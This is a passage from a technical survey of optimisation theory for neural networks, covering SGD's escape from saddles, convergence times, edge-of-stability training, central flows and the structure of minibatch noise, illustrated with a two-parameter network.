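Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, traced such traps to symmetry. Replacing (u, v) by (−v, −u) leaves the product uv unchanged, and the points that this reflection leaves in place, its fixed set, form the line u = −v. The loss on every example is symmetric about the line, so at points on the line no example's gradient has a component across it. Chen and colleagues proved that once SGD is in the fixed set of such a symmetry, it never leaves, for any batch size or step size. Large networks have many of these sets. Two neurons with identical weights in the same layer stay identical, and a neuron whose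 weights are all zero stays at zero if its activation function is zero at zero. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 sets in which two neurons are identical and 100 in which a neuron's weights are all zero.

Taken literally, the dispersive noise assumption fails for any finite training set. There are only finitely many minibatches, so for almost every direction, no two of their gradients differ in exactly that direction. The set of all possible gradients is then narrow. Fang and colleagues intend the assumption for an endless stream of fresh data, or for artificial noise. They show that adding Gaussian noise to one gradient at the start of each round is enough.

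In the two-parameter network with η = 0.1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate moves the parameters about 0.001 from the origin. GD then increases u + v by 10% per step and reaches the scale of the minima after about 70 steps. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) finds that on a quadratic loss, each step multiplies half the squared displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −γ by (1 + ηγ)², and independent noise adds η²/2 times its variance. At the origin both the displacement and the minibatch noise are zero, so the growth never starts. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) replaces the global curvature bound with a generalised smoothness condition, but its proof still makes the noise dispersive by adding artificial noise.

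### Comparing escape times

Beneventano compares how fast three methods escape a saddle whose negative eigenvalue has size γ. In his reading of the literature, GD with injected noise takes about γ^(−2) steps and SGD with replacement about γ^(−3.5). His own result for SGD without replacement, the usual practice of shuffling the data, is about γ^(−1) epochs. These figures measure different things, because the exponent 3.5 in Fang and colleagues' theorem applies to the gradient tolerance ε and the count covers the whole search, which may pass many saddles. In terms of the curvature tolerance δ = √(ρε), the count scales as δ^(−7).

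Fang and colleagues need about 1/(ηδ) steps for a single escape, up to a logarithm. Beneventano's formula gives the number of epochs as a logarithm divided by cγ, where c is η times the number of steps in an epoch. In steps, this is 1/(ηγ) up to a logarithm, which is the same scaling. The results still differ because Fang and colleagues shrink the step size η like δ³, which turns 1/(ηδ) into δ^(−4), while Beneventano holds it fixed.

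Shuffling the data gives SGD a different mechanism for leaving a saddle. It makes successive batches dependent, which adds a small average push that independent batches lack. If the push has a component in the escaping direction, SGD can leave without waiting for a favourable random draw. The push comes from multiplying each example's gradient by that example's Hessian and averaging over the data. At the origin of the two-parameter network, every example's gradient is zero, so the push is also zero and shuffling does not help.

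### Convergence to a saddle or a maximum

A random starting point almost never lies exactly on the line u = −v, so we need to know how SGD behaves near it. Adding and subtracting the two update equations shows that each step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηr and u − v by 1 + ηr. Near the origin r is close to −m, where m is the batch average of xy, so each step multiplies the escaping coordinate u + v by about 1 + ηm. Without label noise, m is an average of x² and cannot be negative, so u + v never shrinks near the origin. With label noise, some batches have negative m, which shrinks u + v and moves SGD back toward the line.

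With inputs x = ±1, label noise of ±4 with equal probability, one example per step and η = 0.3, m is 5 or −3, and each step multiplies u + v by 2.5 or 0.1 with equal chance. The average factor is 1.3, the same as for GD, so the average of u + v grows by 30% per step. But one draw of each factor multiplies u + v by 0.25 over two steps, so in a typical run it shrinks by half per step. After ten steps, the average has grown about 14-fold, while u + v in a typical run has shrunk by a factor of about 1,000 and is larger than at the start in only 5.5% of runs. After 100 steps, that share is about 6 in a million. The other coordinate, u − v, is multiplied by −0.5 or 1.9 at each step and typically shrinks by 2.5% per step, so SGD converges to a saddle that GD leaves.

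Taking logarithms makes this precise. The logarithm of a product of random factors is a sum, and by the law of large numbers that sum divided by the number of factors approaches the average logarithm. Ziyin and colleagues used this in 2021 to prove that SGD converges in probability to a maximum of their one-parameter loss if the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative, meaning that the chance of being more than any given distance from the maximum tends to zero. They point out that earlier escape guarantees assume either bounded gradient fluctuations or added noise, and their example has neither.

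Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the condition to saddles where the minibatch noise vanishes, which they call Type-II. They solved a model that matches the two-parameter network near the origin. Both u + v and u − v shrink if the averages of ln|1 + ηm| and ln|1 − ηm| are negative. For the numbers above, this gives four ranges of step size:

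| Step size η | u + v | u − v | Behaviour near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.133 | grows | shrinks | SGD leaves with uv positive, as at the minima |
| 0.133 to 0.304 | shrinks | shrinks | SGD converges to the saddle |
| 0.304 to 0.438 | shrinks | grows | SGD leaves with uv negative, the wrong sign |
| above 0.438 | grows | grows | SGD is unstable in both directions |

Larger batches make it easier for SGD to escape the saddle. At η = 0.3 with four examples per step, it escapes because the typical growth factor of u + v is 1.09. For small steps, SGD converges to the saddle roughly when η exceeds twice the mean of m divided by the mean of m², so convergence depends on the ratio of signal to noise.

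Chen and colleagues derived a similar condition from the SDE approximation. In this example it puts the start of the trap at η = 0.125, close to the exact 0.133, but it gives no upper limit on η, because the instability at large step sizes comes from the discrete updates. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) uses the continuous-time threshold in its theory but runs discrete SGD in its experiments.

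A shrinking step size restores a guarantee. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Noise of Machine Learning Type* (Wojtowytsch, 2021) reviews a theorem that SGD almost surely avoids critical points whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue if the step size decays like 1/t^p with ½ < p ≤ 1, the noise variance is bounded, and further conditions hold. This fits the table, since a decaying step size eventually falls below 0.133. But 100 steps at η = 0.3 typically shrink u + v by a factor of 2^100, and undoing that at η = 0.05 takes about 2,300 steps. Escape can also be slow at every step size. In the one-parameter example where x is 1 or −1.2, the best step size up to 1 is 1/12, and a typical run then needs about 240 steps to grow by a factor of e, compared with about 10 for GD with η = 1. Ziyin and colleagues show that the best escape rate approaches zero as the hill becomes flatter relative to the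 noise.

There is some evidence of this behaviour in neural networks. In the 2023 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps while randomly changing some labels. With strong label noise and large learning rates, many weights in the layers they examined collapsed to zero. Under strong noise, test accuracy was highest near the boundary of this regime. They also trained a one-neuron network whose loss has two local minima, with sharpness 7.7 and 3.0, and a saddle at the origin. As they raised the learning rate, SGD moved from either minimum to the saddle, and then diverged. It did not move from the sharper minimum to the flatter one, although the usual criterion, based on average squared distance, predicts that it would.

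Networks often start near such saddles because practitioners initialise them with small weights. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) proposes that training moves from one symmetric state to the next, and reports that periods of rapid learning coincide with symmetry breaking.

### The time to reach a global minimum

Escaping from saddles may still leave SGD in a poor local minimum. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimated how long SGD with a constant step size takes to get close to a global minimum. If T is the number of steps, their result is that

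E[T] ≈ exp(E/η),

where the energy E depends on the starting point, the barriers in the landscape and the noise.

The method is large deviations theory, which assigns each path of SGD a number, called its action, that is larger for less likely paths. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with variance ν² in every direction. Without noise, SGD moves downhill with velocity −∇L, so the action of this path is zero. To climb at velocity +∇L instead, SGD needs noise that averages 2∇L over many steps, which adds 2‖∇L‖²/ν² to the action per unit of time. The loss rises by ‖∇L‖² per unit of time during the climb, so the total action is 2/ν² times the height climbed. Azizian and colleagues draw a graph of the critical points, label its edges with these actions, and calculate E from it.

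Azizian and colleagues' test landscape has three minima in a row with two saddles between them. SGD starts at the middle minimum, and the global minimum is on the left. The right-hand minimum is deeper than the middle one. It is not on the direct route, but SGD sometimes falls in and has to climb out again, and these runs dominate the average time. The energy is therefore 2/ν² times the height from the bottom of the right-hand minimum to the saddle between the middle and global minima. They ran SGD 500 times for each of several step sizes. A straight line with the predicted slope fitted the logarithm of the time against 1/η with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line. The times formed two clusters, which roughly correspond to the direct and indirect routes.

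The estimated time is exponential in E/η, so halving η squares it if E stays fixed. The upper and lower bounds match only up to a tolerance κ in the exponent. For any κ > 0 and small enough η, they are exp((E + κ)/η) and exp((E − κ)/η). With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, they differ by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. The lower bound also requires the global minimum to attract SGD strongly enough.

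The energy is zero for every starting point if and only if the landscape has no spurious minima, which are local minima that are not global. In that case, the time grows more slowly than any exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues note that some neural networks provably have no spurious minima, and that in others theorists can bound how deep the spurious minima are.

The theorem requires a "small enough" step size, with no explicit bound given, and a gradient with a global Lipschitz constant. The loss and the length of its gradient must grow without limit with distance from the origin. The noise must be independent from step to step, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and some variance in every direction at every point.

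Minibatch noise often lacks this last property. With N training examples, its covariance matrix has rank at most N − 1, so a network with more parameters than examples always has directions without noise. The two-parameter network has no spurious minima, so an energy calculated from its barriers alone would be zero. But SGD can still converge to the saddle at the origin because the noise is zero there.

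Wojtowytsch studied noise that fades as the loss falls, as it does when a network can fit every example. Under strong conditions, SGD with a small constant step size almost surely converges to a global minimum, even if there are local minima elsewhere, and the loss eventually falls exponentially fast. One condition is that, from any point at an intermediate loss, the noise has some chance of moving SGD into the region near the global minimum in a single jump. SGD then probably stays there, because the noise is weak. But Wojtowytsch warns that the jump may be so unlikely that it would not happen in any realistic run. With a finite training set, the jump may be impossible, because SGD has only finitely many gradients to draw from at each point.

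## What does a finite step size change when there is no noise?

Gradient descent (GD) has no minibatch noise, so the starting point, the landscape and the step size η determine its whole path. Gradient flow depends only on the starting point and the landscape, so any gap between the two is an effect of the finite step. When steps are small, adding a small correction to the loss that gradient flow follows accounts for most of the gap. At the step sizes practitioners use, GD oscillates, and the oscillation changes the path training takes.

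### A correction for small steps

GD moves in a straight line for the whole step, whereas gradient flow turns as the gradient changes. Backward error analysis looks for a flow that ends closer to where the GD step ends. Write this flow as dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) + ηf(θ), with f unknown. Over a time η it moves θ by η times its velocity plus η²/2 times its acceleration, up to terms of order η³. The leading part of the acceleration is H∇L, because the velocity is about −∇L and the gradient changes at the rate −H∇L as θ moves. The flow therefore arrives at

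θ − η∇L + η²(f + ½H∇L) + terms of order η³.

A GD step arrives at exactly θ − η∇L. The two agree to second order if f = −½H∇L. Since H∇L is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the corrected flow is gradient flow on the modified loss

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin derived this loss in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). After one step, gradient flow on it differs from GD by an error of order η³, compared with η² for gradient flow on the original loss. Adding more correction terms reduces the error, which is of order η^(n+2) for a flow with n of them, according to *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023). *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that the method implicitly assumes an analytic gradient, one that equals its own Taylor series near the current parameters.

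The extra term penalises steep places, so GD tends to take a gentler path than gradient flow. In the two-parameter network, ‖∇L‖² equals 2L(u² + v²), so the modified loss is L(1 + η(u² + v²)/2). Under gradient flow on the modified loss, the imbalance u² − v² decays at the rate ηr², where r = uv − 1. Over a time η, this multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r² to leading order, which matches the exact identity for one step.

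From (3, 1) with η = 0.1, the modified flow agrees only roughly with GD. Gradient flow keeps the imbalance at 8, GD ends at 7.68, and the modified flow ends at about 7.9, so it reproduces about a third of GD's change. The curvature at the start is 11.4, so η times the curvature is already above 1. More basically, the modified flow has no sharpness threshold at 2/η. The modified loss is zero at every minimum of L, so its flow can still come to rest at any of them, however sharp.

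### Why no flow can follow a change of sign

A parabola with curvature λ shows where the method breaks down. Each GD step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. A flow that shrinks the error at a constant rate c multiplies it by e^(−cη) over the same time, so the two match if

c = −ln(1 − ηλ)/η = λ + ηλ²/2 + η²λ³/3 + …

The first term is gradient flow, and the second is the correction from (η/4)‖∇L‖². The series converges only while ηλ is below 1. At ηλ = 1, GD lands on the minimum in a single step. Above 1, the factor 1 − ηλ is negative and has no real logarithm. The iterate then crosses the minimum at every step, which a one-dimensional flow cannot do because it would stop at the minimum. Regis and Chewi (2026) also note in *Rod Flow* that no first-order differential equation passes through iterates that alternate in sign.

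| ηλ | GD, per step | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.407 | 0.271 |
| 1.5 | −0.500 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.2 | −1.200 | 0.111 | 0.010 |

In the last row, the error grows under GD but shrinks a hundredfold under the modified flow. Adding terms to the series widens this gap, because every term is positive and speeds up the decay.

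A flow with complex values can represent the change of sign, since the logarithm of a negative number is complex. But *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a flow still cannot track GD over long stretches of neural network training once the sharpness reaches 2/η. In the same paper's neural network experiments, the modified loss approximated GD slightly better than gradient flow did while the sharpness was below 2/η, but it failed once the sharpness reached 2/η, which is when most of the gap between GD and gradient flow arises.

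### Training at the edge of stability

The failure would matter little if the sharpness stayed below the threshold during training. To see whether it does, Cohen and colleagues used full-batch GD to train a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 2/600, the sharpness stayed below the threshold of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, it rose until the network reached 99% accuracy on the training images, a pattern called progressive sharpening.

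With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic loss. The swings were at first too small to affect the loss, which kept falling, but about 215 steps after the crossing the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss GD would then have diverged, but here the loss soon resumed its decline, with further bumps, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, in a regime called the edge of stability.

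To test whether the step size was limiting the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of a run that had already reached the edge. The sharpness began to rise immediately and stopped rising when GD reached the edge again, at the new threshold of 300.

The pattern held for eleven architectures on the same task, each with two loss functions, and for a small transformer trained on text. Polyak momentum raises the threshold and Nesterov momentum lowers it, and in both cases the sharpness rose to the new threshold and settled there.

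Keeping sharpness below the threshold 2/η would make training standard networks on the full CIFAR-10 dataset take far more steps. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network with a numerical approximation to gradient flow, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable along that path, GD would need η below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, training took 329 steps.

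However, with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training, because the loss flattens once the network classifies the examples by a wide margin. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

Nobody has a general explanation of progressive sharpening. Most theories of the edge of stability assume that sharpness rises and try to explain why it stops rising at 2/η. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that progressive sharpening occurs in a two-layer network with two inputs, only one of which is relevant to the output.

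### How the oscillation lowers the curvature

In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) included one more term in the Taylor expansion of the loss to explain why the sharpness stops rising. Starting from a point where the sharpness is 2/η, they tracked the displacement x along the top eigenvector and the amount y by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Along the top eigenvector the loss is nearly a parabola with curvature 2/η + y. A GD step therefore multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y), which gives

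x → −(1 + ηy)x.

The sign of x flips at every step. The swing grows if y is positive and shrinks if y is negative.

Two effects change y. The ordinary step −η∇L raises the sharpness by ηα, where α = −∇L·∇S measures the strength of progressive sharpening. The other effect comes from the swing. GD evaluates the gradient at the displaced point, and the third-order Taylor expansion of the loss adds a term ½x²∇S to the gradient there. GD moves against the gradient, so each step also moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the sharpness. This lowers the sharpness by ηβx²/2, where β = ‖∇S‖² (it is unrelated to the smoothness constant of the convergence proof). Together,

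y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

The term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Its effect therefore accumulates, while the first-order effects of the swing cancel over two steps.

The two equations form a feedback loop. While x is tiny, y rises steadily and passes zero. The swing |x| then grows exponentially, which slows the rise in sharpness and stops it when |x| reaches √(2α/β). Beyond that size the sharpness falls, slowly at first and then fast. The loss spikes because the swing keeps growing until y drops below zero. The swing then shrinks, its effect on the sharpness fades, and progressive sharpening resumes.

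Damian and colleagues replaced the two updates with differential equations for |x| and y. These are a version of the predator-prey equations, and their solutions are closed loops around the equilibrium |x| = √(2α/β), y = 0. The smaller the swing |x| at the start of a loop, the further the sharpness overshoots. For example, y peaks at about 1.9√α when |x| starts at a tenth of its equilibrium value, and at about 2.9√α when it starts at a hundredth.

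They also proved that these dynamics track GD. Their reference path is GD with a projection, after each step, back into the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Apart from the oscillation, GD stays close to this path for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). Its loss exceeds the loss on the reference path by about x²/η, the height of a parabola of curvature 2/η at distance x from its minimum. The loss on the reference path decreases at every step and the oscillation stays bounded, so GD's loss must fall over a long enough stretch even though it sometimes rises.

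The theorem assumes that progressive sharpening continues, that only one eigenvalue is near 2/η, and that the third and fourth derivatives of the loss are bounded. The predictions closely matched the measured loss and sharpness in experiments with a small fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer transformer on sentences labelled by sentiment. After a few cycles the swing settled near its equilibrium size. The bound on the fourth derivative failed in some runs, especially with the logistic loss, and Damian and colleagues had to use a more general version of the equations for those runs. They had no theory for several unstable eigenvalues, where the dynamics looked much more chaotic.

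### The same mechanism in the two-parameter network

With η = 0.5 the threshold is 4. The minimum (2, 0.5) has sharpness 4.25, so each GD step multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.5 × 4.25 = −1.125, and GD cannot settle there. It can settle at any minimum with u² + v² below 4.

GD starts at (2, 0.51), where r = uv − 1 is 0.02. Gradient flow from this point would converge to a nearby minimum with sharpness 4.24. Under GD, r changes sign at every step and grows in size to about 0.2 after 25 steps, while the loss rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.02. Each step also multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − 0.25r², which is very close to 1 at first and about 0.99 when the oscillation peaks. The imbalance starts at 3.74 and at step 26 falls below √12 ≈ 3.46, which corresponds to a sharpness of 4 on the curve of minima. The oscillation then dies out, and GD converges to a minimum near (1.86,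 0.54), with sharpness 3.76.

The exact identity for the imbalance therefore describes the self-stabilisation of this network. For small swings, it agrees quantitatively with the self-stabilisation model, with β = 4(u² − v²)²/(u² + v²), which is 12 where the sharpness is 4. The loss is constant along the curve of minima, so there is no progressive sharpening there (α = 0). Nothing pushes the sharpness back up, so GD goes through half a cycle and stops.

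In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed that when gradient descent with step size η trains a matrix factorisation or a two-layer network, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian) often finishes well below 2/η, whereas in deep networks it finishes just below 2/η. They constructed a simple function that behaves like deep networks in this respect and proved why its sharpness finishes so close to 2/η.

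The step size also determines whether the oscillation ever ends. MacDonald et al., in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, analysed least-squares problems with more parameters than necessary, which include the two-parameter network. The network's flattest minima have sharpness 2, so the critical step size is 1. Below this value, the instability ends in finite time and GD converges to a minimum that need not be the flattest, as in the run above. At the critical value, the instability never ends, but GD still approaches the flattest minimum at a slow power-law rate. Above it, GD ends up alternating between two points on either side of the flattest minimum. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence at the edge of stability for losses that depend only on the product of two parameters.

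The value 2/η also appears, without any Taylor expansion, when GD moves from θ₁ to θ₂ and back again. The two steps are opposite, so the gradients are opposite too, and the gradient changes by −2∇L(θ₁) between the points. The step from θ₁ to θ₂ is −η∇L(θ₁), so the change in the gradient is exactly 2/η times the step. The average Hessian along the segment therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 2/η. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) proves, by summing the change in loss over the steps of a whole trajectory, that the curvature must reach 2/η. The theorem does not predict how long GD stays there or how fast the loss falls. It also requires a continuous Hessian, which rules out ReLU networks unless one smooths the activation function.

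### Central flows

Several eigenvalues usually reach 2/η during training, and their oscillations interact. Cohen, Damian and colleagues gave up on following each oscillation and derived an equation, which they call a central flow, for the average path.

Start with one eigenvalue at the threshold. Write θ = θ̄ + xu, where θ̄ is the average of the parameters over a short window of steps, u (here a vector) is the top eigenvector at θ̄ and x is the displacement along it. The gradient at θ is approximately

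∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ̄).

Now average over the window. The middle term vanishes because x averages to zero. The last term does not, because x² has a positive average σ². Averaged over time, GD therefore follows

dθ̄/dt = −[∇L(θ̄) + ½σ²∇S(θ̄)],

which is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. The strength σ² is still unknown. Cohen, Damian and colleagues determined it from what they observed in experiments, namely that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Only one value of σ² holds it constant: 2α/β, with the same α and β as before. This is the square of the equilibrium swing in the self-stabilisation equations. If α is negative, gradient flow would lower the sharpness on its own, so σ² is zero and the path leaves the edge.

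When several eigenvalues are at 2/η, the unknown becomes the covariance matrix Σ of the oscillation, which is unrelated to the covariance of minibatch noise. Three conditions determine Σ uniquely: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/η, the oscillation may lie only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is 2/η, and the variance may not be negative in any direction. A computer can find Σ at each moment by solving a small convex problem.

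The central flow follows −∇L inside the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and at the boundary it removes the part of −∇L that points out of the region. A larger step size η makes GD move faster but also shrinks the region in which it can move. The loss along the central flow always decreases, and GD's time-averaged loss is higher than the loss along the flow by the sum of the oscillation variances divided by η.

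In the main test, a vision transformer was trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 with squared-error loss and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached it at about step 3,600. In parameter space, GD stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The predicted variances also matched the measured ones, even when three eigenvalues were at the threshold and the individual oscillations looked erratic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also found good agreement on a range of other architectures, and extended the method to RMSProp, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step separately.

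The predictions got worse as η grew. On some problems the flow slightly mispredicted Σ, and the error built up over the run. Large spikes in the loss could also make the flow inaccurate. Both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The claim also covers only runs that start below the threshold. GD from (2, 0.51) in the two-parameter network starts above it, and its final sharpness of 3.76 comes from an overshoot that a flow held at the boundary cannot produce.

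The derivation is not a proof. It uses a "local time average" without defining the window, drops the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, and ignores fluctuations in the sharpness. Most importantly, it assumes that the sharpness is capped, which is the feature of GD that most needs explaining.

In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) looked for a limit in which GD becomes the central flow. Berthier kept η fixed and split the loss into g + εh, where g has a valley of minima and the small term εh pushes the parameters slowly along it. The limit is ε → 0. Taking η → 0 instead would move the threshold to infinity, so GD would never reach it. As ε shrinks, three time scales separate. GD swings across the valley at every step, a self-stabilisation cycle takes about 1/√ε steps, and noticeable movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps.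 With ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

Berthier expanded the path in powers of √ε. The leading term is the central flow on the valley, and the next term contains the oscillations and the cycles. The calculation matches terms order by order without bounding the remainder, so Berthier presents the result as a well-supported conjecture. The calculation still assumes that sharpness along the limiting path stays at or below 2/η. Berthier notes that this assumption and the central flow both fail on some artificially constructed losses.

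### Models that keep the oscillation

The central flow adjusts Σ instantly, so it does not reproduce the cycles that GD goes through when it first reaches the edge. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) describes the central flow's three conditions as static, since they must hold at every point of the path. Several models from 2026 instead give the oscillation its own equation.

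Regis and Chewi made backward error analysis work despite the changes of sign. They treat two successive iterates as the ends of a rod. The rod's midpoint moves smoothly. The half-difference δ between the ends flips sign, but the matrix δδᵀ changes smoothly, so a differential equation can track it. On a parabola with curvature S, this equation makes the rod shrink if S is below 2/η and grow if S is above it, which reproduces GD's stability threshold. If the loss flattens away from the minimum, as in ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, the rod stops growing when its squared half-length reaches (S − 2/η)/Q, which is exactly the squared amplitude at which GD oscillates forever. The rod model was as accurate as central flows on representative networks, though Regis and Chewi intended it for the steady phase of the edge of stability, after the first spikes.

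Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, uses three equations that also cover the onset. The centre of the oscillation moves along the average of the gradients at its two ends. The direction of the oscillation turns towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The size x of the oscillation obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where S is the sharpness at the centre. For small swings around the minimum (2, 0.5) with η = 0.5, this multiplies x by e^0.125, or about 1.133, in the time of one step, compared with 1.125 for GD. Nothing in the equations requires the sharpness to stay near 2/η. It does so because a growing x changes the gradient at the two ends and steers the centre towards lower curvature.

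Marion tested Edge Flow on a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a residual network and a vision transformer, with two loss functions and small subsets of CIFAR-10. It tracked the loss and sharpness of GD and reproduced the overshoot and the damped oscillation of the sharpness at the onset. On the convolutional network, Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to GD, so the extra detail made little difference to the long-run path. The timing of Edge Flow's oscillations was somewhat off and depended on how finely Marion discretised the equations.

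In GD, the step size sets both the threshold 2/η and how far the centre moves in each step. Edge Flow also separates these two roles. Marion kept the threshold and simulated the time of one GD step in eight smaller substeps. On a small fully connected network, the loss spike at the onset disappeared, while the sharpness still settled at the threshold. The spike therefore comes from taking coarse steps through a sharp turn, and self-stabilisation can occur without it. The finer version also stayed stable at step sizes where GD diverged, but each substep takes about three times as much computation as a GD step.

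If x is exactly zero, its equation keeps it at zero, and the centre follows gradient flow past the threshold. Marion therefore never let x fall below a small floor, which stands in for rounding errors and other small disturbances. A higher floor made the oscillation respond sooner and reduced both the overshoot and the spike. Marion suggests that a little noise along the top eigenvector would help in the same way in large training runs. The model has no proven error bound, and Marion has not proved that the feedback loop stabilises the sharpness.

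Chodron de Courcel (2026), in *Gradient descent at the Edge of Stability*, couples the average path to the time-averaged covariance of the oscillation and lets both change at similar speeds, so the model can follow the spikes. Its central quantity is a free energy, the original loss plus a curvature-dependent term that acts as entropy. For a two-layer network with very many hidden units and a stable oscillation, Chodron de Courcel derives an equation for the joint distribution of the weights and their fluctuations. Its solution moves downhill on a free energy for the whole distribution, much as gradient flow moves downhill on the loss. Experiments on matrix factorisation and CIFAR-10 supported the model's predictions for the size of the oscillations.

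## What is minibatch noise like, and why are successive steps not independent?

The usual model of SGD represents minibatch noise by adding a random vector to each GD step, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed covariance matrix Σ. This makes the mathematics manageable, but real minibatch noise is not exactly Gaussian, constant in covariance, or independent between steps.

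How a theory models minibatch noise can change what it predicts. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) discusses a widely used theory that replaces this noise with adversarial noise or with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions. Under that theory, no efficient algorithm can learn parity functions, whose value depends on whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of bits is odd or even. But ordinary SGD can learn them on at least one network, although a highly artificial one.

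### Noise that depends on the position

In the two-parameter network, write p = uv − 1 for the error of the product. With label noise ε that has variance σ² and is independent of x, the gradient on one example is (px² − xε)(v, u), and for B independent examples the noise covariance is

Σ = (1/B)(σ² + p² Var(x²)) (v, u)(v, u)ᵀ.

At a minimum p is zero, and the Hessian H equals (v, u)(v, u)ᵀ. For B = 1 this gives Σ = σ²H. The noise covariance Σ has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue, σ²(u² + v²), corresponds to the steep direction, so there is no noise along the curve of minima. The noise variance at the minimum (5, 0.2) is about 12.5 times the variance at (1, 1), so a model with one fixed Σ is wrong at almost every minimum.

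Without label noise, only the term in p² remains, and it vanishes as the network fits the data. If x is a standard Gaussian variable, the total noise variance is 4L(u² + v²)/B, which is proportional to the loss L. Wojtowytsch treats such scaling as the defining property of noise in machine learning. It follows from the squared-error loss, for which the gradient on an example is the prediction error times the gradient of the network's output. The squared length of the gradient on an example is therefore twice the loss on that example times the squared length of the output gradient. If the output gradient is bounded, the noise variance is at most proportional to the loss.

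Such noise can remove the floor that a fixed step size leaves in the standard convergence proof. Suppose that the variance is at most aL for some constant a, that the curvature is at most β, and that ‖∇L‖² is at least ΛL for some Λ > 0 (a Łojasiewicz inequality). For η ≤ 1/β the descent inequality then gives

E[L(θ_next)] ≤ (1 − ηΛ/2 + aβη²/2) L(θ).

The factor is below 1 whenever η is below Λ/(aβ), so the expected loss falls exponentially to zero even with a constant step size. The inequality with Λ fails at saddles where the gradient is zero but the loss is positive. Wojtowytsch's results also do not cover the cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero.

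### Few directions, unequal strengths

When parameters outnumber training examples, some directions carry no noise, and the strength of the noise varies widely among the others. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, computed the eigenvalues of Σ for LeNet, which is a small convolutional network, and for a two-layer fully connected network, using the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images. In most cases the k-th largest eigenvalue was roughly proportional to k^(−s), with s about 1.3 to 1.4 for LeNet and 0.87 for the fully connected network. At s = 1.3, the tenth eigenvalue is about a twentieth of the largest and the hundredth is about one four-hundredth. The pattern held before and after training.

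Many theories go further and assume that Σ is proportional to H near a minimum, as it is in the two-parameter network with label noise. The argument is that the full gradient is small near a minimum, so the covariance of the example gradients is close to the average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ. For a classifier whose predicted probabilities match the labels, that average is close to the Hessian. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reviews experiments that support the approximation for image networks and, less closely, for a transformer. It also cites a warning that, in theory, even slight mismatches between predictions and labels can break the approximation.

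Earlier checks had compared only the small eigenvalues of the two matrices. Xie and colleagues found a more serious discrepancy in the largest ones, which sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, both near minima and far from them. Proportionality must also fail at the minima of the two-parameter network if it can fit every example, because Σ is zero there and H is not. The same is true at the origin, with or without label noise.

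### How random curvature produces heavy tails

A random quantity has a power-law tail with index α if the probability that it exceeds t falls like t^(−α) for large t. A smaller α means a heavier tail, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. A Gaussian tail falls faster than any power. SGD can give the parameters a power-law tail even when the data are Gaussian, because the curvature varies between minibatches.

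To see this in the running example, hold u fixed and train only v. The network is now a linear regression with curvature u², and one step of SGD changes p to exactly

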